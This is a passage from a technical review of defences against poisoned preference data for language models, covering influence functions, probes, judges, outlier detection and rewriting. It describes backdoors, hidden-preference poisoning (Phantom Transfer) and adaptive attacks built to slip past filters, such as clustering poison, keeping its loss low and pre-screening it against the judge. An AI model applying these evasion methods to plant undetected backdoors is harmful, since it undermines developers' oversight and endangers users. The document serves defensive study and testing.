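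Storing the gradients is also a problem, because each pair's gradient takes up 160 megabytes. Min and colleagues shuffled the entries of each gradient, applied a random projection and added up the values in equal-sized bins. This shrank each gradient to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving the dot products. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and scoring then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. Once a developer has the compressed gradients, trying a different reference set takes little more time than computing the gradients for that set.

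Zhang and colleagues score pairs without using gradients. They train a second copy of the model on the reference set and measure how much lower its loss is on each training pair. They combine this difference with the current model's margin on the pair. For 5,000 pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters, the two measurements took 5 minutes on one GPU, compared with 10 hours for gradient-based scores.

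Activation probes use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. The developer separately averages the activations for answers that show a behaviour and for answers that do not, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction associated with the behaviour. A pair gets a high score if the difference between the activations for its chosen and rejected answers points the same way. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probes like these are first-order approximations to a form of influence function, and according to a summary of the paper, they are more than 20 times as fast as gradient methods. In a test on real post-training data, Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions as well when trained on the 5% of examples that a probe rated safest as when trained on the full dataset, and it scored substantially lower for harmful behaviour.

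A language-model judge can also produce the ranking by scoring how strongly each answer shows a behaviour the developer describes. This method needs no gradients or activations.

### Finding labels that researchers flipped

Besides flipping labels to favour long answers, Min and colleagues ran a sycophancy experiment in which they flipped 4.17% of the labels so that the more flattering answer won. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a random flipped pair as more suspect than a random untouched one. The AUC was 0.711 for sycophancy and 0.80 for length.

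Each reference set was built around the fault it was meant to detect. The set for length held 2,629 pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and short, and the set for sycophancy held 171 pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and objective. The content of a set mattered more than its size. Fifty reference pairs were enough for accurate detection, but the AUC was only 0.620 when the pairs came from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset. A developer who does not know what an attacker wants cannot tailor a reference set in this way, so detection would probably be less accurate for unknown poison.

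The attribution filter also caught more of the flipped labels than two language-model judges did at the same rate of false alarms. It beat GPT-4o by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 25.6% and 11.9%. Both judges date from 2024, and current models might well do better.

Even with an AUC of 0.80, a developer would find it hard to choose a threshold. The length experiment had 984 flipped labels and 14,016 untouched ones. A filter with this AUC might flag 60% of the flipped labels (about 590) and 20% of the untouched ones (about 2,800). Most of the untouched labels were correct, though some were already wrong.

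Flipping the labels of the most harmful pairs and retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on the short-answer and less sycophantic sets. The same sets were used to define harm, so the gain is weaker evidence than a gain on separate data would be.

Min and colleagues also used the scores to correct a labeller. They simulated an expert, who labelled 432 pairs, and a non-expert, who labelled 8,218 pairs and weighted qualities such as correctness and length differently from the expert. They used influence scores measured against the expert's pairs to identify which of the non-expert's labels helped and which did harm. Adjusting the non-expert's weights accordingly raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. Real labellers may also disagree about how correct an answer is, but the simulation excluded this kind of disagreement.

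### How many pairs to delete

Detecting bad labels is useful only if the retrained model improves, and the gains can be small. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. They scored the pairs against 100 reference pairs, using an iterative method to approximate the effect of H^−1. Their best result came from deleting the worst-scoring 10% of pairs, which raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all of them, but this gain was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000 pairs.

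Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared these scores with gradient similarity, which leaves out H. Deleting the pairs that gradient similarity rated most harmful did about as well as deleting pairs at random, and they suggest that curvature matters for finding harmful pairs. The evidence for this is thin, because the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst, and it is hard to see why one would work and the other fail except by chance. Gradient similarity was clearly better at finding helpful pairs. Deleting the 30% it rated most helpful left the reward model no better than guessing, while deleting the 30% that the influence scores rated most helpful left it at about 56% accuracy.

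Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with middling scores made better training data than the pairs scored as most helpful. They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, split them into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third separately. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the model's loss on separate test pairs. The top third lowered the loss at first, but it later rose again, and the bottom third raised it. They attribute the later rise to the model overfitting the reference set, which is only a rough sample of what people prefer.

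They therefore set two thresholds and keep only the pairs that score between them. Using the scores that take less compute on Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 64% of the pairs. The resulting model's answers beat those of the supervised fine-tuned model 84% of the time, compared with 78% after training on all the pairs and 75% after training on a random 64% of them. Training on only the dropped pairs gave a win rate of 64%, so even those improved the model. The test measured general answer quality, so it does not show that the kept pairs are free of poison or that the highest-scoring pairs can be dropped without harming safety.

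### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the fault they then looked for. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied one that arose by accident. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the family that includes Olmo 3, refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with them, but only when they came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit.

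They used another model to write 8,000 harmful requests, added formatting instructions, and found 150 that only the DPO model complied with. For each of these, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the DPO model's answer, then averaged the differences to get a probe. For all 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe.

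The highest-scoring pairs had prompts that asked for something explicit or insulting, often with detailed instructions on style, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer refused and the rejected one complied. Some of these refusals were excessive, such as one that declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. A low score on this probe therefore means that a pair pushes the model towards refusal, which is not always what a developer wants.

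Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO. This cut harmful compliance by 63% on 120 prompts from real conversations that they had not used to build the probe. Swapping the labels on the same pairs cut harmful compliance by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. The linear example predicts this larger effect from swapping. Both interventions made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

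Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number chosen by a gradient-based method or a GPT-5-mini judge. At the smallest deletion size, the other two methods reduced it more. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe (12 hours on an H100 GPU), $320 with the gradient method (128 hours) and $500 with the judge. The probe's $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests, which required 100 answers from each of two models to each of the 8,000 candidate requests, with and without the added instruction.

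The biggest reduction, 84%, came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the answers, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair that contained an answer from any of four of them. They chose the four using a variant of the probe that looked for a close match to any one of the 150 examples. This approach is much less selective, and would remove about 37% of the pairs if all twenty models had written equally many answers. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four, so a developer could not count on finding the best set at the first attempt.

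### Predicting the effect before training

Influence functions need a model trained on the uncleaned data, as did the probe for OLMo 2. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict what preference data will teach before anyone trains on it. Goodfire, the interpretability company where they work, calls this predictive data debugging.

The researchers pass each pair through the model as it stands before DPO. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of simpler features, produces a list of features for each answer. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusal or a type of formatting. The researchers group related features and test which groups appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, both across the whole dataset and within clusters of similar pairs.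 They predict that DPO will strengthen the features that are more common in chosen answers.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3. For features across the dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the model changed. For effects tied to a particular kind of prompt, the predictions explained 58%, partly because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. They measured responses to prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures may be lower for other prompts.

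The method found several behaviors that nobody had meant to teach. Some pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests presented as fiction, and after DPO the model was less safe on standard tests. Others reward praising users who ask nonsensical physics questions, or providing links on sensitive topics, most of which the trained model invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) also describes a cluster of fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish, which a developer would be unlikely to have tested for.

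Fixing the faults was harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four behaviours that depend on the prompt, including the physics praise and the invented links. All four fell on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Deleting explicit fan fiction from the DPO data did not stop DPO from strengthening the model's tendency to write it. The model had already learned it from a much larger cluster of the same material in the supervised fine-tuning data.

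They got better results on the lost safeguards by changing the reward than by deleting data. They scored how strongly each answer showed the unwanted concept, multiplied that score by a constant and subtracted the result from the reward. Across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising unnecessary ones. Deleting data can at most stop the model from learning something from it, whereas increasing the constant can push the model further in the right direction.

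They also planted a fault by rewriting 5% of the data in both training stages so that the answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions. The pipeline detected the planted concept, and their interventions largely removed it.

### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee (2026) found that attribution filters mostly did not work on a chatbot's ordinary habits, although they had expected them to. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 example answers for supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs, and picked seven behaviours that became more common, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, giving left-leaning answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with probes, other activation methods, a language-model judge and EK-FAC, which computes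 influence scores with an approximate Hessian. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

For almost every behaviour, deleting examples at random worked about as well as filtering them by score. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". The exception was refusal, which filtering reduced, and probes and the judge were the best at finding the examples responsible. Filtering with one probe also seemed to remove references to ethical theories, but the resulting model had failed to become a working assistant.

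In Rosser and Lee's experiment, removing every bold marker from the data did not make the model use less bold type either. This result is in doubt because a reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing bold type from the right examples does help.

Faulty scoring methods could have produced the same failure, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned to give bad advice in one area starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked worst.

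| Method | Bad examples deleted | Harmless examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

Most of the methods clearly work when half the data is obviously bad. The exception is EK-FAC, which deleted more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment.

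Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, got better results from EK-FAC in a similar test. On an equal mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Filtering by EK-FAC still worked at least as well as filtering by the classifier. They computed the EK-FAC scores from the contrast between aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which cancels whatever the answers have in common. This may explain some of the difference from Rosser and Lee's results, though nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

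Their main experiment used 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate, while deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40% and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Because some bad examples do more harm than others, a method that is good at detecting bad examples can still be poor at choosing which ones to delete.

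The ranking also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. A developer who computes scores on a small model and applies them to a larger one should therefore expect the filter to work less well.

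### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement probably arises because some behaviours depend on many more pairs than others. If all 100,000 pairs contribute equally to a behaviour, the 10,000 with the highest scores account for a tenth of it, and no ranking can do better than chance. If 5,000 pairs account for most of the behaviour, a filter that finds them can remove most of it. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 looks like the second case, since thousands of pairs contain one answer that complies and one that refuses.

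The choice of method cannot fully explain why filtering worked in one case and failed in another. Blank and colleagues failed to filter out Olmo 3's sycophancy using Xiao and Aranguri's probe method, even though the probe worked best at the same layer in both studies. The same method removed much of a different fault in another model from the same family, which was also trained on preference pairs.

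The model's abilities before fine-tuning also matter. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of their seven behaviours were already present then, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any chat data will bring out. When they trained the model only on programming problems, every behaviour except refusal still became more common. Adding the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal brought refusal back. Filtering worked somewhat better when they repeated two of the deletion experiments starting from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text.

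Preference pairs may be easier to filter than example answers. In the linear model, anything the chosen and rejected answers share cancels out of d, so the pair teaches only their differences. An example answer teaches all its features at once, including the general manner of an assistant. This advantage disappears if the same small difference appears in much of the dataset, as it did in Olmo 3's preference data.

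In that situation it makes more sense to score sources than single pairs. Influence scores are approximately additive, so a developer can sum them over all the pairs from one annotator, contributor or answer-writing model. An effect too small to notice in any one pair may be obvious in the total for 10,000. The total also depends on how many pairs a source supplied, so the developer should compare averages too, or the largest supplier may look like the worst.

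## Checking whether poisoned pairs get past the filter

Most tests of attribution filters use faults that nobody has tried to hide, such as flipped labels or openly bad advice. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the filter works and designs the data to get past it, is harder to stop. Most tests against such attackers have used data other than preference data.

The basic check for any filter is to plant poisoned pairs in a copy of the dataset, run the filter and count how many of them it deletes. Recall is the share of planted pairs that the filter deletes, and precision is the share of deleted pairs that were poisoned. Recall is hard to interpret without knowing how much data the filter deleted, because deleting 10% of the data at random also catches about 10% of the poison.

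The developer then trains on what is left and tests whether the attack still works. A filter that catches 80% of 500 planted pairs still leaves 100, and Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned ratings to plant a false headline in their multiple-choice test. A good result applies only to the kind of poison the developer planted, so it helps to know which kinds a filter is likely to miss.

### Pairs the model already fits

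A pair's influence score includes the factor σ(−m), so it shrinks as the model learns the pair and the margin m grows. In the linear reward model, this factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, which reduces the score about 28-fold if nothing else changes. At a margin of 1, as in the earlier DPO example, the score has only roughly halved, so the problem is worst when long training produces large margins.

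The model tends to fit successful poison well. A backdoor usually takes many similar pairs, and each one makes the others easier to learn. Once the model has learned from 200 pairs to comply whenever a trigger appears, all 200 may have large margins and small scores. A small score is a fair estimate of the effect of deleting one pair, because the model would still learn the backdoor from the other 199. But the developer wants to know the effect of deleting all 200, which the sum of their scores can greatly underestimate.

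Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, demonstrated the problem on a task they had made unrealistically easy. They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labeled "airplane". The classifiers sorted new handwritten zeros almost at random when trained without those 150 images, but classified every zero as an airplane when trained with them, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

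None of the four standard influence estimators tested consistently put the zeros among the five most influential training images. Influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest. The classifiers had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs.

Their remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its own length before comparing it with others. In the linear example, this turns the gradient −σ(−m)d into −d/|d|, so the pair gets the same score at a margin of 4 as at a margin of 0. Their best estimator, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), applies this at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

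GAS = Σ (η/b) × cos(∇ℓ_i, ∇ℓ_test)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, η is the learning rate at each one, b is the batch size, and the cosine measures how closely the gradients of training example i and a test example align. Early checkpoints help because the model has not yet fitted the poison. GAS is better suited to finding suspicious examples than to predicting the effect of deleting them, because it no longer estimates the resulting change in loss.

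Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on four published attacks against image, speech and text classifiers. In the text attack, 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000 made the classifier misclassify the attack's targets 98% of the time. Starting from one misclassified example, their method deleted 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean data. In the hardest image attack, it deleted only 65% of the poison.

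The method starts from one example where the attack succeeded, then keeps deleting data and retraining until the attack fails on it. The attack's success rate on other inputs is therefore more informative. The overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for an image backdoor.

The defenders also tried two adaptive attackers, both on images. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a ranking puts all the poison ahead of all the clean data. The first attacker modified the hardest image attack so that the poison would work and still have a low GAS score. This attacker had to approximate the score, since the exact value depends on a training run that the poison changes. Detection fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The second attacker built a backdoor from images that already looked uninfluential, and detection fell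 by 7%, to 0.93.

These losses are small, but the evasion still hid a lot of poison. In three of the four settings for the modified attack, the method deleted 36% of the poison or less before the chosen error disappeared. Hammoudeh and Lowd say the method may also fail if there are very few poisoned examples, if there are so many that they no longer stand out (such as 10% of the data), or if the poison is no more influential than clean data. They say only experiments can settle whether the last condition holds.

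### A trigger missing from the reference set

The cleaning tests with GAS started from an example of a successful attack. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such example, and the reference set probably won't contain one by chance.

The linear model shows how this can affect the scores. Suppose the reward model has one feature for refusing a harmful request and another for refusing when the prompt contains the trigger. A clean safety pair without the trigger has the feature difference d = (1, 0). A backdoor pair, which has the trigger and marks the harmful answer as better, has d = (−1, −1). Suppose also that the clean pairs contribute 0.2 to the curvature of the loss along their direction, and the much rarer backdoor pairs contribute 0.002 along theirs. Then H has the rows (0.202, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.002), and H^−1 has the rows (5, −5) and (−5, 505).

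| Reference pair | d_ref | d_ref^T H^−1 d for the backdoor pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal, no trigger | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Correct refusal, with trigger | (1, 1) | −500 |

A negative score marks a harmful pair, so a reference pair with the trigger exposes the backdoor. If the reference pair lacks the trigger, the backdoor pair's score is exactly zero, because giving that pair extra weight changes only the second feature's weight, which has no effect on prompts without the trigger. Renormalising the score leaves it at zero.

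This result depends on an accurate H. Without H, the score would be −1, the same as for an ordinary flipped pair, so a cruder method might catch a backdoor that an exact one misses. The developer can plant a backdoor to measure how much a real filter depends on the trigger, scoring the data once with the trigger in the reference set and once without it.

A developer can also search for inputs that are under attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd score every training example's influence on each of many test inputs. Very few training examples have a strong influence on an ordinary input, but an input that an attacker has targeted has an unusual cluster of strong influences. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore rank the inputs by how extreme their highest scores are.

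This worked almost perfectly for the two backdoors and the text attack. For the hardest image attack, the true target's average rank was 1.16, which worsened only to 1.28 against the adaptive attacker. The search still needs at least one input that sets off the attack. For a backdoor in a language model, finding one might mean checking real users' prompts after deployment.

Having a triggered example may not be enough if the attacker uses several triggers. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B during supervised fine-tuning. They took a response that one trigger had produced and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score contained the same trigger. The methods they tested included DataInf, the approximation that Min and colleagues used on preference pairs.

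| Number of triggers | Influence methods correct | Activation similarity correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 31–52% | 100% |
| 5 | 16–43% | 96–100% |

Activation similarity looks for training examples that produce similar activations inside the model. The test is stricter than a developer needs because it counts a poisoned example with a different trigger as a mistake, even though the developer would want to delete that example too.

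Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They mixed harmful examples with harmless ones and used each method to look for the source of a harmful response. When half the examples were harmful, influence methods ranked a harmful one first at least 82% of the time. When 8% were harmful, influence methods did so at most 21% of the time, while activation similarity did so at least 96% of the time. In practice, poisoned examples usually make up less than 8% of the data.

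Li and colleagues think part of the problem is damping, a constant that software adds to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. In a large fine-tuned model, damping can make H^−1 close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would explain why methods with and without H performed similarly. They also argue that changes in a model's parameters are a poor guide to changes in its behaviour. Their results don't show that activation similarity would withstand an adaptive attacker, because the harmful examples in these tests resembled each other and nobody tried to disguise them.

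### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Outlier detection has a different weakness, since it depends on poisoned examples being unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured how much an attacker gains by planning for this kind of detection. They trained linear classifiers to recognise spam in the Enron email dataset and to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive. The defender used five types of detector, based on distance from the class average, distance along the line between the two class averages, training loss, the main directions of variation in the data, and distance from the nearest neighbours.

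Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, despite the detectors. The older attacks tested, which took no account of such defences, did not get past them. A developer who had tested only against those attacks would have thought the detectors adequate.

The new attacks place poisoned points close together, so that none looks isolated, and choose positions that stay within the detectors' limits. The attacker can also keep the training loss on these points low, so deleting the examples with the highest loss does not solve the problem. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one example can move the model, sometimes increased the damage because it also made the model less able to fit the poison separately from the clean data.

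The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most suppliers of preference pairs would know. The poison was also just a few points repeated many times, so deduplication might catch the equivalent in preference data unless the attacker varied the wording.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) tests outlier detectors on preference data for models that answer questions about images. Each pair has an image, a question and two answers. The attacker changes only the image, by amounts too small for a person to notice. In one task, the image shows a green traffic light, the chosen answer calls it green and the rejected answer calls it red. The pair is correct, but because of the altered pixels, training on it also pushes the model towards calling red lights green.

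The clean dataset had 12,283 pairs. Adding 2% poison, or about 250 pairs, made a 2-billion-parameter model misidentify red lights as green in 98% of test images, while it still identified 97% of green lights correctly. In another task, 2% poison made the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 80% of images.

A judge checking these pairs one at a time would have no reason to reject them, because the answers and labels are right. The researchers also ran three outlier detectors on features from CLIP, a separate model that represents images as lists of numbers. Deleting the most suspicious 10% of images removed between 0.3% and 12.9% of the poison, depending on the detector and the version of CLIP, while random deletion would have removed 10%. Two of the detectors caught less than 1%, which means they rated the poisoned images as more typical than the clean ones, although nobody had designed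 the images to fool them.

Jian and Yang did not test an attribution filter, but one might do better. Their attacker selects pairs using a score that is almost the same as an influence score without H, measured on images of the kind the attack targets. A developer with such images in the reference set could calculate a similar score and use it to look for the same pairs.

However, the timing of the scoring would matter. When Jian and Yang recalculated the selected pairs' scores after DPO, the scores had fallen in all three tasks. They attribute the drop to the model having absorbed the poison. This resembles the low-loss problem in Hammoudeh and Lowd's classifiers, and it suggests that a filter should also use checkpoints from early in training.

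The attacker also needed the weights of the starting model. When images prepared for one model were used to poison three others, the attack succeeded in 12.5% to 59% of cases. The result does not apply directly to text, because an attacker cannot change a word by an amount too small to notice.

### Harm spread over every example

Ranking examples is of little use if they all do a similar, small amount of harm. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built such a dataset. They had a model write short answers to the prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions, while following a hidden instruction to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, one answers a question about converting 15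 degrees Celsius with "59°".

Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The researchers asked each model in 50 different ways about its favourite person, country or other kind of thing, and counted how often it named the target. After training on data about Reagan with a random tenth deleted, GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan 78% of the time, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

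The attack survived 11 treatments of the data, one of which was a control that randomly deleted 10% of it. The others included filters for unusual word frequencies, language-model judges, four outlier methods and a rewrite of every answer. One judge received a full description of the attack, including the target, but flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Word-frequency filters flagged 4% to 5%, about the same share as in clean data. The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. Filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks on GPT-4.1 mini.

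The judge's failure is less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to screen the answers. They ran it three times on each answer and discarded any that it flagged even once, so the attacker had in effect tested the data against the defence in advance. A judge can do well when each poisoned example contains something it can detect. In another test, the poisoned answers followed a secret code, and a judge that had the code removed all 1,035 of them without deleting any clean examples.

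The larger limitation is that Phantom Transfer used instruction data for supervised fine-tuning, and in most of the experiments all of it was poisoned. If a filter deletes 6% of a fully poisoned dataset, everything left is still poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the count. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Hillel and colleagues found the opposite for false claims planted through user ratings. Phantom Transfer also included a version with a trigger, which survived the informed judge and rewriting, but half of its data was poisoned.

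A contributor who controls 600 of 100,000 preference pairs is therefore unlikely to succeed this way. An attack through a model that writes many of the answers is more realistic. The closest known case in preference data is the unintended sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced in Olmo 3, and filtering did little to remove that either.

Preference pairs may offer some protection, because a model trained on them learns only from the differences between the two answers. Generating both answers with the same model might therefore weaken a hidden preference, but Draganov and colleagues did not test preference training.

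To check for this kind of harm, the developer can plant a source instead of a set of bad pairs. A model with a hidden preference that the developer knows about would write the chosen answers for a tenth or a third of a trial dataset. The developer would then check whether that model stands out in the filter's totals for each source.

### Comparing scores before and after a change of meaning

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) tries to find backdoors by changing the test inputs. Its premise is that an ordinary training example should affect a sentence and its negation in opposite ways. For example, a film review that helps the model recognise praise should have the reverse effect when "not" is added before the same praise in the test sentence. A poisoned example teaches the model to react to a trigger, so its influence should stay strong and keep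 the same sign when the sentence is negated.

With a single change of meaning, the method performed badly. Only 23 of the 653 examples it flagged were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Even that result came from test sentences chosen because they contained the most trigger words. A defender who does not know the trigger could not choose sentences this way.

Li then combined six changes, such as replacing words with their opposites, paraphrasing and reordering clauses. The test set had 1,000 sentiment examples, 3.3% of them poisoned. Flagging the examples whose scores varied most across the changes caught all the poisoned examples with 66% precision. Requiring several types of change to agree caught 91% of them with no false alarms.

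The evidence from other models is weaker. The combined method needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. With 5% of the data poisoned, a simple threshold on the influence scores caught all the poison, but at 5.9% precision, so it must have flagged about 85% of the data.

In a test on mathematics problems, deleting the 100 most suspicious examples removed the backdoor completely, although only 15 of them were poisoned. The training set has about 7,500 problems, of which 1% were poisoned, so roughly 60 poisoned examples should have remained. It is unclear why they had no effect.

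The main experiments do not include an adaptive attacker, and nobody appears to have tried the method on preference pairs. To reverse a reference pair, the developer would have to change the prompt so that a different answer really became better, for example by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. Swapping the pair's label would be useless, because in the linear model this reverses the sign of every training pair's score, including those of the poisoned pairs.

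### How widely a gradient is spread

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the reference set altogether. They calculate the gradient of each training example in the model's output layer, where it forms a large matrix. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into directions and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. They take the 16 largest values, divide each by their total to get shares p, and calculate the spectral entropy:

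entropy = −Σ p log p / log 16

The result is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The researchers found that poisoned examples had higher entropy. They attribute this to the model having to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the bad output from a poisoned example, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The filter looks for two peaks in the distribution of entropy and deletes every example above the low point between them.

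The tests used Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, normally with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99% of the time. After filtering, they never succeeded in any of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and recall was 100%.

The filter also deleted clean data. On the WebQA dataset, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 70% to 73%. With perfect recall, that means 42% to 46% of the deleted examples were clean. The filter takes only 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At that rate, computing a single gradient for each of 100,000 pairs would take about half an hour to an hour and a half.

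All four attacks taught the model to add the same sentence, containing a malicious link, to its answers. That sentence is very different from a normal short answer to a factual question, so the poisoned pairs' gradients may have been unusually easy to recognise. The attacks all came from earlier research, so none was an adaptive attack on spectral entropy.

If the developer applied Zhao and colleagues' score to the DPO gradient, it could not distinguish a flipped label from a correct one. At any given point in training, flipping a pair's label only multiplies its gradient by a negative number. This scales all the singular values by the same factor, so their shares and the entropy stay the same. The score might still detect an unusual trigger or an answer that the attacker had written.

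### Rewriting the data

A developer who can't find the poison can try to disrupt it by having another model rewrite every answer, which works without any single example having to look suspicious. This was the most effective of the main defences against Phantom Transfer, although Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal.

The results for naming the exact target look better. Compared with deleting a random 10% of the data, rewriting reduced the attack's success in seven of eight combinations of target and model. With GPT-4.1 mini, success fell from 78% to 24% when the target was Reagan, but rose from 36% to 52% when it was the United Kingdom. The average fell from about 58% to 36%, a substantial reduction, though most of the attack's success remained. The researchers did not adapt the attack to rewriting, so an attacker who expected rewriting might lose less.

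Jian and Yang tested something similar on preference pairs with images. They randomly cropped or resized the poisoned images, or saved them with JPEG compression, before DPO. Compression kept the attack on car colours weak even when the attacker added more poison. The other attacks still succeeded, though some needed more poison. After cropping or resizing, 3% poison still produced the false identification of Trump about 90% of the time. These attackers did not adapt to the defence either.

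Rewriting text pairs carries the extra risk of changing which answer is better. A rewrite might remove a necessary warning from the chosen answer or correct the mistake that made the rejected answer worse, so the developer would need to recheck the labels afterwards. Any bias in the rewriting model will also reach the whole dataset.

### Which results come from preference data

| Defence | Data in the tests | Adaptive attacker |
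|---|---|---|
| Renormalised influence (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | images, speech and text with class labels | yes, on images only |
| Outlier detection (Koh and colleagues) | emails and film reviews with class labels | yes |
| Influence functions and activation similarity (Li and colleagues) | example answers | no |
| Judges (Draganov and colleagues) | example answers | in part, since the attacker screened the data with the same judge model |
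| Influence after changes of meaning (Li) | sentiment and mathematics examples | none in the main experiments |
| Gradient entropy (Zhao and colleagues) | example answers | none in the main experiments |
| Rewriting text (Draganov and colleagues) | example answers | no |
| Outlier detection and altered images (Jian and Yang) | preference pairs with images | no |

Only the last row concerns preference pairs. Neither that study nor the earlier ones on text pairs tested an attribution filter against an attacker who knew how the filter worked. The closest evidence is the small losses Hammoudeh and Lowd found against adaptive attackers, but they were testing image classifiers.

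A developer who wants to rely on such a filter therefore has to test whether poisoned pairs get past it. One group can design the poisoned pairs with full knowledge of the scoring method and the reference set, while another runs the filter without knowing what has been planted. If the first group cannot get a working backdoor past the filter with 600 pairs, a contributor who controls as many pairs but knows less will probably fail too.

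## Checking whether the filter removes good safety examples

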